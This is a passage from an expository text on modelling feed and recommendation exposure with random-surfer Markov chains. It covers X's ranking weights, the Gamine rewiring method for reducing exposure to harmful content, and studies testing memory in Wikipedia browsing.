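All three studies used recommendations attached to an item. Dash and colleagues distinguish these from personalised recommendations, which depend on a user's past behaviour, and leave the latter to future work. The distinction matters for the random surfer because each row of the transition matrix has to apply to everyone viewing that row's item. Related-items pages come reasonably close to meeting this requirement, since much of the list depends on the item and a visitor can return to the page and find similar links. Sites may still adjust the list to a visitor's location or history, which is why the auditors made each comparison from a single internet address.

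A home feed has no such links. X builds a new For You feed for each request, using a ranking model that takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares as input. Two people who have just read the same post can therefore see different posts next. People also move through a feed mainly by scrolling, so they often reach the next post without choosing it.

The feed also removes posts that the user has already seen. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on X's published code, the feed removes posts older than 48 hours as well. A surfer who can never return to a post visits each one at most once, so each post's long-run share of visits is zero. A useful stationary distribution needs states that the surfer can revisit.

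### Choosing the state for a feed

The choice of state determines what a forecast can cover and how much data it needs. The table assumes 10,000 posts and 29 topics, the number of genres on IMDb.

| State | Probabilities to estimate | Possible forecast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last item | 100 million | Individual items, if they stay available | Ignores the user and everything seen earlier |
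| Last topic | 841 | Topics | Treats all items on a topic as the same |
| Last three topics | 707,281 | Topics, with some memory | Many sequences are too rare to estimate |
| Whole history | Grows with every post seen | Individual users, by simulation | No state ever recurs |

Topics are attractive because they outlast posts. The 2019 audit by Dash and colleagues tabulates how often films in one genre link to films in another. On Google Play, films in seven genres, including comedy, horror and documentary, nearly always linked to films of the same genre.

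To turn a table of links between topics into a transition matrix for visits, we have to weight each page by its visits. Suppose that in the four-page example pages 1 and 3 are about sport and pages 2 and 4 are about news. The news pages have three outgoing links in total, two of which lead to sport, so counting links gives a probability of 2/3 of going from news to sport. Both of those links are on page 2, and page 4's only link leads to page 2. Counting links therefore gives page 2 twice the weight of page 4, although it gets only a third more visits. Weighting the pages by visits lowers the probability to 4/7. Since sport pages always lead to news, this gives sport its correct share of visits, 4/11 or 36.4 percent, while counting links would give it 40 percent.

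Even the correctly weighted topic table can give a wrong forecast once the ranking changes. Doubling the weight of the link from page 2 to page 1 lowers sport's share to 6/17, or 35.3 percent, because page 1 always leads to page 4, where visitors spend an extra click on news before they return to sport. The table predicts no change, because the new weight only diverts visitors from one sport page to another. A topic-level forecast is exact for any starting point only if all the items on a topic have the same probability of leading to each of the other topics.

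Using the whole history as the state avoids this problem, but then there is no stationary distribution because a history only gets longer. A forecaster would instead have to simulate users one at a time by giving a history to the ranking model, choosing the user's response, adding it to the history and repeating. X released a small pretrained version of its ranking model in May 2026, so outsiders can try this on a small scale. They still need a way to choose the users' responses. They could use the model's own predictions, but then they couldn't use the simulation to find where those predictions are wrong.

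### From predicted actions to a score

Even if the forecaster has chosen a state and knows how the platform scores its candidates, the scores do not give the probability of moving to each item. On 13 August 2026, X published the weights its production system used at the time. The table applies four of these weights to one user's predicted actions on three invented posts.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A | Post B | Post C |
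|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the post | 0.4 | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| Like | 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| **Score** | | **0.063** | **0.035** | **−0.083** |

The other weights include 1 for a repost, 20 for copying a link to share the post, and −234 for reporting the post. These weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of actual likes and reports, as X explained in a note it added after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, as Antipov notes, so for a typical post reports subtract less than half of what likes add.

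The scores cannot be used as link weights. Post C has a negative score, and no probability can be negative. Post A's score is nearly twice post B's, although the user is less than half as likely to open post A. The score reflects how much X values each action, and many of those actions, such as liking a post, do not take the user anywhere. X's model also scores each post without considering the other candidates, but the chance that someone opens a post depends on what else is on the screen.

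Suppose X shows the three posts in order of score. The geometric rule with p = 0.5 would give post A 57 percent of the clicks because it is first. The full cascade model gives each post its own click probability, here 5 percent for A, 12 percent for B and 8 percent for C. Then 5 percent of users open A, 11.4 percent open B (12 percent of the 95 percent who move on) and 6.7 percent open C (8 percent of those still left). The other 77 percent open nothing. Post A now gets the fewest clicks, with 22 percent of the total, compared with 49 percent for B and 29 percent for C.

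This is still an approximation. If the platform trained its model on clicks from real feeds, the predictions may already include some effect of position, and the cascade model would count it twice.

The order of the feed can also differ from the order of the initial scores. X halves the score of each further post by the same author, though never to less than a quarter, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Later steps separate similar posts and move some posts by little-known authors to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. A forecaster therefore needs the lists that users saw, or enough of the system to reproduce them.

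The formula itself changes too. In 2023 a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. In the weights of August 2026 it was worth five. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's commentary on the public code, lists four changes to the weight for "not interested" after August, which took it from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight for a like rose proportionally more over the same period, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for "not interested" fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like.

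## Predicting and reducing exposure to harmful content

A platform that can forecast how a ranking change will shift attention can also start with the shift it wants and find changes that would produce it. *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (Coupette, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) applies this approach to harmful content. Its method leaves the harmful items on the site and replaces a small number of recommendations so that a random surfer visits fewer harmful items.

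### Counting harmful visits

Their surfer continues after each visit with probability α and otherwise leaves, like the reader in the session view of PageRank. (The paper itself uses α for the probability of leaving.) This is an absorbing random walk, in which leaving is an extra state that the surfer can enter from any item but never exit, so every session eventually ends. The walk's fundamental matrix is F = (I − αP)^(-1), whose entry F_ij is the expected number of visits to item j in a session that starts at item i.

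Each item also has a cost c_j, from 0 for harmless to 1 for most harmful. The exposure of item i is the expected number of visits in a session that starts there, with each visit weighted by its cost:

h_i = Σ_j F_ij c_j.

Adding up h_i over all starting items gives the expected total exposure, f. It measures visits, not how often the platform shows an item. If one session starts at each of n items, then

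f = (n/(1 − α)) · Σ_j π_j c_j,

where π is the stationary distribution with uniform starting points. Reducing total exposure therefore means reducing the long-run share of visits that go to harmful items, weighted by how harmful they are.

### Replacing one recommendation

Suppose page 4 of the four-page site is harmful, with a harm score of 1, and α = 0.85. The table shows each page's exposure with the original links and after each of two possible replacements.

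| Session starts at | Original links | Page 1 links to 2 instead of 4 | Page 3 links to 1 instead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | 1.94 | 0.50 | 1.82 |
| Page 2 | 1.51 | 0.59 | 1.35 |
| Page 3 | 1.61 | 0.89 | 1.35 |
| Page 4 | 2.28 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| **Total** | **7.35** | **3.49** | **6.67** |

Both replacements swap a link to the harmful page for a link to a harmless one, but the first cuts the total by 52 percent and the second by only 9 percent. The second sends surfers to page 1, whose only link leads to page 4, so most of them still reach the harmful page one click later.

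In general, suppose that item i recommends k instead of j, and that the surfer follows the new link as often as the old one. Total exposure then falls by

αP_ij N_i (h_j − h_k) / (1 + αP_ij (n_j − n_k)).

Here N_i is the expected number of visits to i when one session starts at each item, and n_j is the expected number of visits to i in a session that starts at j. This is de Kerchove and colleagues' formula for changing the links on one item, with harm-weighted visits in place of visits to a group. For the first replacement it gives 3.273/0.849 = 3.86, which matches the table. The denominator is again positive, so a replacement helps exactly when the new item has a lower exposure than the old one. Replacements help most on items that surfers visit often.

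### Why the best set is hard to find

A platform would want to replace many recommendations at once, and the benefit of each replacement depends on the others. Trying every combination is infeasible. Even the smallest YouTube network in the study has 202,075 recommendations, so there are more than 10^372 ways to choose 100 of them, not counting the possible replacements for each.

Coupette and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find the best set unless P = NP. They show that solving it would also solve the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line. They turn each point into a recommendation that the platform could replace, and arrange the links so that the replacements reduce exposure the most when the matching points touch every line.

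A greedy method makes the best single replacement, recalculates, and repeats. An item is safe if a surfer starting there can never reach anything harmful. If the network has at least as many safe items as there are links on any unsafe item, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest possible reduction, because replacements have diminishing returns. All the YouTube networks in the study and about two thirds of the news networks met this condition.

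The guarantee applies only to the reduction in exposure. If the best set would remove 90 percent of exposure, the greedy method might remove only 57 percent, leaving more than four times as much exposure as the best set would. The guarantee also no longer holds when the platform limits how much relevance can be lost, since the safe items may then be unavailable as replacements.

### How Gamine chooses

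The authors' algorithm, Gamine, is a fast version of the greedy method:

1. Calculate N_i and h_i for every item by repeated multiplication, without inverting a matrix.
2. For each existing recommendation, find the permitted replacement with the lowest exposure.
3. Rank these candidates by the numerator of the formula alone, which is quicker to compute. Calculate the full reduction for the top 100 and make the best replacement.
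4. Repeat with the updated links until the allowed number of replacements is used up.

The shortcut in the third step seems to lose little accuracy. In tests on small artificial networks, the numerator and the full formula were almost perfectly correlated.

Gamine limits the loss of quality using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of ranking quality. Each recommended item contributes its relevance score divided by log₂(1 + r), where r is its rank among all items by relevance to the current page. On every page, the sum for the new list divided by the sum for the original list must stay above a threshold q.

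For example, suppose the five items in a list and the next candidate all have equal relevance scores. Replacing the fifth item with the sixth-ranked candidate lowers the NDCG by 1 percent, while replacing the first item with it lowers the NDCG by 22 percent. Setting q = 0.95 therefore allows only the replacement of the fifth item. Because the relevance scores come from a model, retaining 95 percent of the NDCG does not guarantee that 95 percent of viewers will stay satisfied.

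### Results on YouTube and news networks

The YouTube networks contain either 40,415 videos with at least 100,000 views or 150,572 videos with at least 10,000. The researchers estimated how relevant each video was to every other from recommendations that an earlier team had collected, then linked each video to its 5, 10 or 20 best matches. The news networks contain between 11,931 and 93,455 articles from January 2021, each linked to the articles with the most similar text.

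In the smaller YouTube network with five recommendations per video and α = 0.95, an average session of 20 videos included just over 8 harmful ones. With q = 0.95, 100 replacements cut that number by half. The reductions were smaller when sessions were shorter. The starting figure is weak evidence about YouTube as a whole, because the collection concentrates on selected political and anti-feminist channels and 53 percent of its videos are labeled harmful.

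Replacing 0.05 percent of the recommendations could have such a large effect mainly because a few videos in these networks receive a great many links. A simpler method, which took the most visited video and replaced its most harmful recommendation, did nearly as well as Gamine. Starting from the most exposed video instead worked poorly, because surfers may rarely reach the pages that link to it.

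On the news networks, 100 replacements reduced exposure by at most about 30 percent. Links there are spread more evenly, so no single article matters as much. Harmful and harmless articles also link to each other more often, so fewer replacements keep surfers away from harmful articles for long.

With a strict limit on relevance (q = 0.99), Gamine often replaced a harmful video with one that was equally or more harmful. This can lower total exposure if the new video leads to less harm later in the session, but a platform might find the swap hard to defend.

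All these reductions are for a modelled surfer, with everything except the replaced links held fixed, and no real viewer used the new lists. The model assumes that people who would have clicked on the harmful item are just as likely to click on its replacement. In the four-page example, if half the readers of page 1 went to page 4 anyway, perhaps through search, the reduction would be 24 percent instead of 52. The paper also acknowledges that starting sessions equally often at every item is unrealistic. A recommender that retrains on new clicks may bring back the links that Gamine removed.

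The calculation also omits harm outside the platform. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) considers a recommender that never suggests harmful items, although users can find them elsewhere. If its recommendations change what users want, it can still cause harm indirectly, and simple methods of reducing that harm can fail badly.

### A short way out is not enough

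Gamine was a response to *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* by Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022), who wanted to stop viewers from getting stuck among radical videos. They label each item harmful or neutral, and define a harmful item's segregation score as the expected number of clicks before a surfer who starts there reaches a neutral item. Their algorithm replaces recommendations one at a time to lower the highest score in the network, also subject to a limit on NDCG.

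The highest scores in their YouTube networks ranged from 328 to 719 clicks. The surfer cannot leave before reaching a neutral item, so a high score is better read as a sign of a nearly closed group than as a realistic number of videos watched in a row. With q = 0.9 and five recommendations per video, ten replacements cut the highest score by more than 40 percent. With ten recommendations per video, 50 replacements cut it by nearly 80 percent.

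This measure stops counting at the first neutral item, so it misses any later return to harmful content. Suppose a harmful video links only to a neutral one, which links only back to it. The segregation score is 1, the lowest possible. But with α = 0.95, a session that starts at the harmful video includes 10.3 harmful visits on average, about half of all its visits. If the neutral video instead linked only to a second neutral video, which linked only back to it, the session would include just one harmful visit, but the segregation score would still be 1.

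Coupette and colleagues ran Gamine and the earlier algorithm on their YouTube networks. With q at 0.9 or above, Gamine did better even on the segregation scores, because the earlier algorithm ran out of permitted replacements that would lower the maximum. With q = 0.5, the earlier algorithm reduced segregation more, but Gamine still reduced total exposure more, in one case by twice as much.

Later work keeps the random surfer but changes how the algorithm chooses replacement links. *Mitigating radicalization in recommender systems by rewiring graph with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a program by trial and error to pick links that lower a radicalisation score. On video and news data, the algorithm of Fabbri and colleagues reduced the score faster at first and then levelled off, while the trained program kept improving. Berjawi (2025), in *Cybersecurity and Cyber Intelligence Measures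 for Monitoring, Preventing, and Mitigating Radicalization Pathways*, describes the method in more detail and criticises both earlier algorithms for following fixed rules. But the surfer's next step still depends only on the current item, so the model of the viewer is no more realistic. *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (2026) instead uses link replacement to distribute PageRank more fairly.

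### Who decides what is harmful

In the YouTube studies, every video gets the label of its channel. The earlier team had sorted the channels into categories, and Coupette and colleagues assigned harm scores to these categories in four ways. The last row shows the average number of harm-weighted visits per session under each assignment, with the same network and surfer.

| Channel category | Binary, narrow | Binary, broad | Graded, first version | Graded, second version |
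|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alt-lite | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Intellectual dark web | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Incel and "men going their own way" | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Men's rights and pick-up artists | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average exposure per session** | **6.5** | **8.5** | **4.5** | **2.6** |

The forecast and the recommended replacements both depend on how harmful each item is judged to be, which mathematics can't settle. For example, someone must decide whether a podcast from the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of commentators critical of progressive politics, is three times or half as harmful as a pick-up artist's video. For the news networks, the harm scores come from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates whole outlets, so a false story from a well-rated outlet counts as harmless. Coupette and colleagues warn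 that biased scores could turn the method against political opponents or minorities, and recommend auditing the scores before and during use.

If the harm label for item j is wrong by e, the total exposure is wrong by e times N_j, the expected number of visits to that item. On the four-page site, labeling page 2 too high by 0.1 adds 0.94 to the total, while the same mistake on page 1 adds only 0.50. Missed harm is a particular problem because Gamine selects replacements with the lowest calculated exposure, so it can select a harmful video that was labeled harmless.

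One test simulated random errors by swapping or reversing the costs of some videos. For moderate numbers of errors, the median change in exposure was close to zero, but the largest changes were for videos that the errors made look safer than they were. Real errors may be worse, because one wrong channel label affects all of that channel's videos in the same direction.

Language models could judge each item separately. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, had models compare pairs of items and moved the more harmful ones down the list. They report that this worked better than two commercial moderation tools on simulated lists of 20 items. But some of the figures are puzzling. For randomly drawn lists with 10 percent harmful items, the paper reports that only 70.5 percent of the first five items were harmless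 before reranking, where one would expect about 90 percent. The method also leaves the definition of harm to whoever writes the prompt, or to the model if the prompt doesn't include one.

Another option is to let users decide which videos are unwanted. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, treat a video as unwanted if the user reports it or asks not to see it recommended. Their method filters recommendations so that the expected share of unwanted videos stays below a chosen limit, and fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched without complaint. But on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, only about 29 percent of users gave such feedback in a month, and more than 95 percent of those flagged at most one video in a hundred. Viewing time is no substitute, because people watched flagged and unflagged videos for similar proportions of their length.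 Flags would also miss the radical videos that Fabbri and colleagues worry about if the people watching them are glad to see more.

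## How closely the random surfer matches recorded browsing

The audits and the rewiring studies counted the visits of an imaginary surfer. Researchers can compare that surfer with real readers using server logs, which record the pages people request from a website. They can check whether the surfer's long-run shares of visits match the actual shares of page views, and whether readers' next clicks depend on pages they saw before the current one. A surfer without memory can match the shares of page views even when readers' clicks depend on earlier pages.

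### Page views on an Austrian encyclopedia

Geigl, Lamprecht and colleagues (2015), in *Random Surfers on a Web Encyclopedia*, compared the random surfer with recorded browsing on Austria-Forum, an online encyclopedia about Austria. They took 59 days of logs, removed requests from bots, and crawled the site for its links. They then calculated each page's share of visits in three ways. The first used a uniform surfer, which follows every link on a page with equal probability. The second used a click-weighted surfer, which is more likely to follow links that visitors clicked more often. When either surfer teleports, it lands on a page chosen at random. The third used the recorded page views directly, including those of people who arrived from a search engine. The later experiments with promoted links on three websites relied partly on this study.

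| Shares compared | Correlation at α = 0.85 | Correlation at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform surfer and click-weighted surfer | 0.98 | above 0.9 |
| Uniform surfer and page views | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Click-weighted surfer and page views | 0.47 | 0.29 |

These are Pearson correlations, which equal 1 when one set of shares rises exactly in line with the other and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the fraction of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. At α = 0.85, the two surfers account for 96 percent of the variation in each other's shares, but the uniform surfer accounts for only 14 percent of the variation in page views and the click-weighted surfer for 22 percent. The paper concludes that the uniform surfer is a good model of navigation as long as people do not use search engines.

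The figure of 0.98 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the click-weighted surfer's weights are built on the uniform surfer's. The researchers start with a weight of 1 for every link, then add 1 + ln t to each link that visitors clicked t times. A link that nobody clicked keeps its weight of 1. If visitors clicked one of a page's two links 1,000 times and the other 10 times, the weights are 8.9 and 4.3, so the surfer follows the popular link 67 percent of the time, although it received 99 percent of the real clicks.

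The logarithm is meant partly to keep prominent links, such as those in a navigation bar, from dominating the result. That may be reasonable for measuring a page's importance, but a forecast of visits needs to include the effect of prominence, because a ranking changes how prominent each link is.

A few very popular pages can also produce a high correlation by themselves. If five pages have shares of 80, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent in one model and 80, 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent in another, the correlation is 0.99, although the last four pages rank in opposite orders. Visits on Austria-Forum are highly concentrated too. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all pages have equal shares and close to 1 when one page has nearly everything, is 0.96 for the uniform surfer, 0.83 for the click-weighted surfer and 0.70 for page views. The shares of some pages differed by a factor of ten between the two surfers,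 and differences between the surfers and the actual page views reached a factor of 100.

Search engines probably explain much of the mismatch with page views. The average session lasted 1.95 clicks. If each of these clicks is a page view, about half of all views were the first in their session, and the site's links did not lead to them. Lowering α to 0.2 makes the surfers teleport more often, but it brought only the uniform surfer closer to the page views, and only slightly. When they teleport, the surfers still land on every page equally often, whereas search engines send people to particular articles. Geigl and colleagues suggest a surfer who becomes more likely to teleport with each click. Estimating v from the landing pages in the logs would be more direct, but they did not try this.

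### How far readers follow links

The value α = 0.85 is too high for the sites where researchers have measured α. Geigl and colleagues quote estimates that Gleich and three co-authors made in 2010 from people's click trails. The last column converts each α into an average session length, 1/(1 − α).

| | α | Visits per session |
|---|---|---|
| Usual value for PageRank | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| Web as a whole | 0.60 to 0.72 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
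| Wikipedia | 0.33 to 0.43 | 1.5 to 1.8 |

A session length of 1.95 on Austria-Forum would correspond to an α of about 0.49. Encyclopedias may have low values because search engines often take people directly to the article they want, so they have no reason to click further.

A lower α reduces the effect of a ranking change. On the four-page site, with sessions starting on any page, doubling the weight of the link from page 2 to page 1 raises page 1's share by 4.5 percentage points when α is 0.85, but only 1.9 points when α is 0.4. For a site like Wikipedia, a forecast with the usual α would overstate the effect of new link weights and understate the importance of where readers arrive. None of the measured values describes a feed where people scroll to the next post.

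### Does the previous page matter?

In *Wikipedia Reader Navigation*, Arora, Gerlach and colleagues (2022) tested the Markov property on eight language editions of Wikipedia. They used logs from March 2021 to extract the sequences of articles that readers visited by following links, including 811 million sequences in English. They also generated artificial sequences with a random surfer whose link weights came from that month's click counts. The surfer chooses each link based only on the current article, so any systematic difference between the real and artificial sequences suggests that readers' choices also depend on earlier articles.

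Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much knowing the previous article in a reader's sequence helps to predict the next one. It is 0 if the previous article does not help and 1 if it fully determines the next, and it corrects for patterns that arise by chance in small samples. Among articles with more than 100 sequences passing through them, fewer than 10 percent had an AMI above 0.1, and fewer than 0.1 percent had one above 0.6.

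Even an AMI of 0.1 can represent a fair amount of memory. Suppose half of an article's readers come from page A and half from page B, and all of them go on to either C or D. An AMI of 0.1 could mean that 68 percent of the readers from A choose C, compared with 32 percent of the readers from B. Most articles had values closer to zero.

Small effects of memory can also add up over a long session. The researchers measured how far readers moved from the subject of their first article, using a numerical representation of each article's opening text. In English, the surfer drifted 11 percent farther than real readers after three clicks, 29 percent farther after five, and 69 percent farther after nine. Real readers evidently stay somewhat connected to their starting subject. But only 0.5 percent of the English sequences contained ten or more articles, so the largest differences affect very few readers.

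#### Guessing the next article

Another test measured how well a model trained on each type of sequence could predict the next article from the last two. The model ranks the candidates by probability and scores 1 if the article the reader chose is first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank. All the models had the same form, and each was tested on real sequences kept out of the training data.

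| Sequences used for training | English | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | 0.369 | 0.388 |
| Surfer weighted by all clicks | 0.325 | 0.361 |
| Surfer weighted by public click data | 0.316 | 0.270 |
| Surfer choosing links uniformly | 0.017 | 0.050 |

On English Wikipedia, replacing real readers with a surfer who has the right click counts but no memory lowers the score by 0.044. Replacing the click counts with equal weights lowers it by a further 0.308. Good link weights therefore matter much more than memory for predicting clicks on Wikipedia. The public click data omit links with ten or fewer clicks in the month, to protect readers' privacy. On Persian Wikipedia, which has far fewer recorded sequences, this omission lowers the score more than the lack of memory does.

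The uniform surfer, which looked almost perfect on Austria-Forum, is nearly useless here, but it does much better at estimating how closely two English articles are related. Its sequences were as good as real ones for that task, with correlations with human ratings of 0.771 and 0.769. The task depends on which articles are linked and very little on which links people use. A surfer's success at one task is therefore a poor guide to how well it forecasts exposure.

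#### What the surfer was given

Several features of the study make it easier for the surfer to match real browsing. Every artificial sequence has the same first article and the same length as a real one, so the surfer doesn't need to predict where people arrive or when they leave, which the surfers on Austria-Forum got wrong. The study also considers only sequences with at least two articles, which leaves out people who read one article and leave.

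About 75 percent of the English sequences contained exactly two articles. In these, the surfer copies the first article and chooses only the second, and the reader has no earlier article to remember, so memory can affect only the remaining quarter. The short sequences partly reflect how people use Wikipedia, not a flaw in the test. If most people click once, a model without memory describes most sessions well. The result is less informative about a service where people watch twenty videos in a row.

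Real visits also branch, as when a reader opens three links from one article in separate tabs, or goes back and chooses a different link. Arora and colleagues recorded each visit as a tree of articles and picked one path at random from the first article to an end point, so their sequences never include a step back to an earlier article. Such steps are the clearest case of memory, because where the back button leads depends entirely on where the reader has been. Piccardi, Gerlach and colleagues examined billions of page requests in *A Large-Scale Characterization of How Readers Browse Wikipedia* (2023) and found that the structure of visits varies greatly.

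Studies that include this behaviour find a worse match between the random surfer and recorded browsing. Meiss, Gonçalves and colleagues (2010) analysed the web traffic of a thousand users and concluded that PageRank is a poor model of how people navigate. Users did not choose links uniformly or jump to random pages, and they often returned to bookmarked pages or backtracked. *Stochastic Models for Tabbed Browsing*, by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, combined a Markov chain for pages with a model of how tabs open, split and close. Adding tabs explained only 15 to 25 percent of the gap between measured browsing and simple PageRank.

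### How many past pages should the model use?

The order of a Markov model is the number of recent pages that determine the next step. The random surfer is a first-order model. A second-order model also uses the page before the current one, and a zero-order model uses neither and draws every visit according to overall popularity.

Borges and Levene, in *Evaluating Variable Length Markov Chain Models for Analysis of User Web Navigation*, use an invented log to show how first- and second-order models differ. Of the 21 visitors to page 3, 10 went on to page 4, so a first-order model gives this step a probability of 48 percent. But only 2 of the 9 visitors who came from page 1 took it, compared with 8 of the 12 who came from page 2. A second-order model gives the two groups separate probabilities of 22 and 67 percent.

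Researchers disagree about whether real browsing calls for higher-order models. *Are web users really Markovian?* (2012), by Flavio Chierichetti and three co-authors, concluded from statistical tests that a first-order model is not enough. Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models*, objected that the earlier paper compared models only by their likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the recorded paths. When both models are fitted as closely as possible to the data, a higher-order model never has a lower likelihood than a simpler one, because it includes the simpler model as a special case. It can also use its extra probabilities to fit coincidences. When Singer and colleagues generated clicks at random among 26 states, the likelihood still rose with every increase in the order.

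#### The price of extra parameters

The usual remedy is to penalise a model for each additional parameter, meaning each additional probability that must be estimated from the data. With S states, a model of order k has S^k(S − 1) parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) selects the larger model only if it raises the natural logarithm of the likelihood by more than the number of parameters it adds. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) multiplies that threshold by half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about eight for 10 million clicks. Singer and colleagues also used Bayesian methods, which average the likelihood over all possible parameter values, and cross-validation, which tests each model on clicks not used to fit it.

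Their largest dataset, with 10.8 million page views of 360,417 articles, came from Wikigame, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Every method that penalised complexity selected order zero. Taken literally, this means that the links on the current page have no influence on where players go next, which is impossible in a game about following links. Singer and colleagues attribute the result to having too little data per article and still consider a first-order model plausible. That judgement did not come from the tests, although Geigl and colleagues later cited the paper as showing that first-order models explain page navigation best.

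AIC and BIC were certain to favor the zero-order model over the first-order model, whatever the players clicked. A first-order model of 360,417 articles has about 130 billion parameters, because the formula counts every pair of articles as a possible click, although most pairs have no link between them. To be preferred under AIC, the model would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 130 billion. Even if it predicted every click perfectly, the gain over a zero-order model would be at most about 13 per click, or less than 200 million in total. These two tests therefore can't be used to determine whether the players had any memory.

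#### Memory in topics

The choice of model order was more informative when the researchers replaced each article with its topic. With 25 topics, plus a marker to separate one path from the next, a second-order model has only 16,900 parameters. Most of the methods now gave order two as the best choice. They also gave order two for a smaller game, Wikispeedia, and order three for a day of ordinary browsing on the news site MSNBC, with 4.3 million page views in 17 categories. The longer people had stayed on a topic, the more likely they were to stay for another click. This was most extreme for weather on MSNBC, where 90 percent of the steps from a weather page led to another weather page.

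But memory in the sequence of topics does not prove that people remember anything. Suppose again that pages 1 and 3 of the four-page site are about sport and pages 2 and 4 are about news. The surfer has no memory by construction, yet a surfer who has just moved from sport to news returns to sport on the next click with probability 1/4, while one who has just read two news pages in a row always does. This happens because the previous topic helps to identify which news page the surfer is on. Three quarters of the surfers who arrive from sport land on page 4, which leads to page 2, while anyone on a second news page in a row must be on page 2, which leads only to sport.

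Grouping pages into topics can therefore create apparent memory, and so can pooling readers with different interests. A forecaster who uses topics as states cannot assume that the current topic is enough to predict the next one. A second-order topic model, which also uses the previous topic, would at least distinguish the two cases on the four-page site.

The games are also an unusual kind of browsing because each player has a target and earlier clicks give clues to it. Arora and colleagues warn that results from such games do not carry over directly to ordinary reading. They also think it is misguided to look for one correct Markov order. Most of the paths in their data show little memory, but some small groups of readers, such as journalists researching a story, may depend heavily on their browsing history. A first-order surfer imitates Wikipedia readers well, but Arora and colleagues do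 not claim that those readers follow a first-order process.

### Why a chain fits the traffic it came from

A forecaster with a platform's complete click records can build a surfer that matches its page views much better than those on Austria-Forum. The match would be close to automatic. Let N_i be the number of recorded views of item i, N_ij the number of clicks from i to j, and s_j the number of sessions that start at j. Every view of j either starts a session or follows a click, so

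N_j = s_j + Σ_i N_ij.

Now estimate the probability of going from i to j as Q_ij = N_ij/N_i. The rest of each row is the probability that a session ends there. Substituting N_ij = N_i Q_ij gives

N_j = s_j + Σ_i N_i Q_ij.

This is the balance condition for a surfer with the recorded starting points, click probabilities and exit rates. Because every recorded session ends, the condition has only one solution. The actual page views satisfy it, so the surfer reproduces them exactly. The derivation only counts arrivals and departures, so it holds however much readers' clicks depend on the pages they visited earlier. Borges and Levene similarly note that a first-order model matches the frequency of every two-page path by definition, but not of longer ones.

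The fit is no longer exact if the modeller guesses how often sessions start and end on each page. PageRank uses the same α for every item, but real readers leave some pages much more often than others. Such errors usually matter less when sessions are long, because nearly every view then follows one click and leads to another, but they matter a lot on Austria-Forum, where about half of all views start a session. The click-weighted surfer there also used compressed click counts and gave positive weights to unused links, which helps explain why its correlation with page views was only 0.47. With the raw counts and the recorded starts and exits, the correlation would have been 1, but that would not have shown whether the surfer can forecast.

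The random surfer can match recorded visit counts exactly and still produce a wrong forecast. Suppose 100 readers reach an article from page A and all continue to C, while another 100 reach it from page B and all continue to D. The surfer's click probabilities for this article are one half each for C and D, which correctly gives each page 100 visits. Then the platform demotes the article on page A, so that only 50 readers arrive from there. The surfer now forecasts 75 visits each to C and D, but if readers keep following the same paths, C gets 50 and D gets 100.

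| | Visits before | Forecast after | Actual visits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| D | 100 | 75 | 100 |

The surfer spreads the loss evenly over C and D, but only C loses readers. This error didn't show in the original traffic because it cancelled out at that mix of arrivals. A ranking change alters the mix, so the forecast can be far off even if leaving out memory did not worsen the fit. On Wikipedia, where most articles have a low AMI, these errors should usually be much smaller.

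The example even assumes that the forecaster knows how many readers the demotion will turn away. Click records from the old ranking show how often people chose each link in its old position, but the forecaster needs the rate for its new position. Matching last month's page views does not test an estimate of that rate.

In one test, Arora and colleagues used the March sequences to predict which links editors would add to Wikipedia in April. They ranked pairs of unlinked articles by how often readers who started at one later reached the other. In most languages, about 40 percent of the top 1,000 predictions were correct, and the click-weighted surfer usually did about as well as the real sequences. But the test included only pairs that already had at least ten recorded indirect paths between them, and it counted a prediction as correct if an editor added the link, whether or not anyone clicked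 it. To test an exposure forecast, researchers would have to make it before a ranking change and compare it with the visits that follow.

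## When past clicks change the ranking

When a system learns from clicks, each new ranking changes which items people visit, and those visits change the link weights, so a forecast that holds the weights fixed goes out of date. Sometimes the process still settles on one set of visit shares, which a formula can give in advance. In other cases, small early differences determine which of several possible outcomes occurs.

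### Copying what others bought

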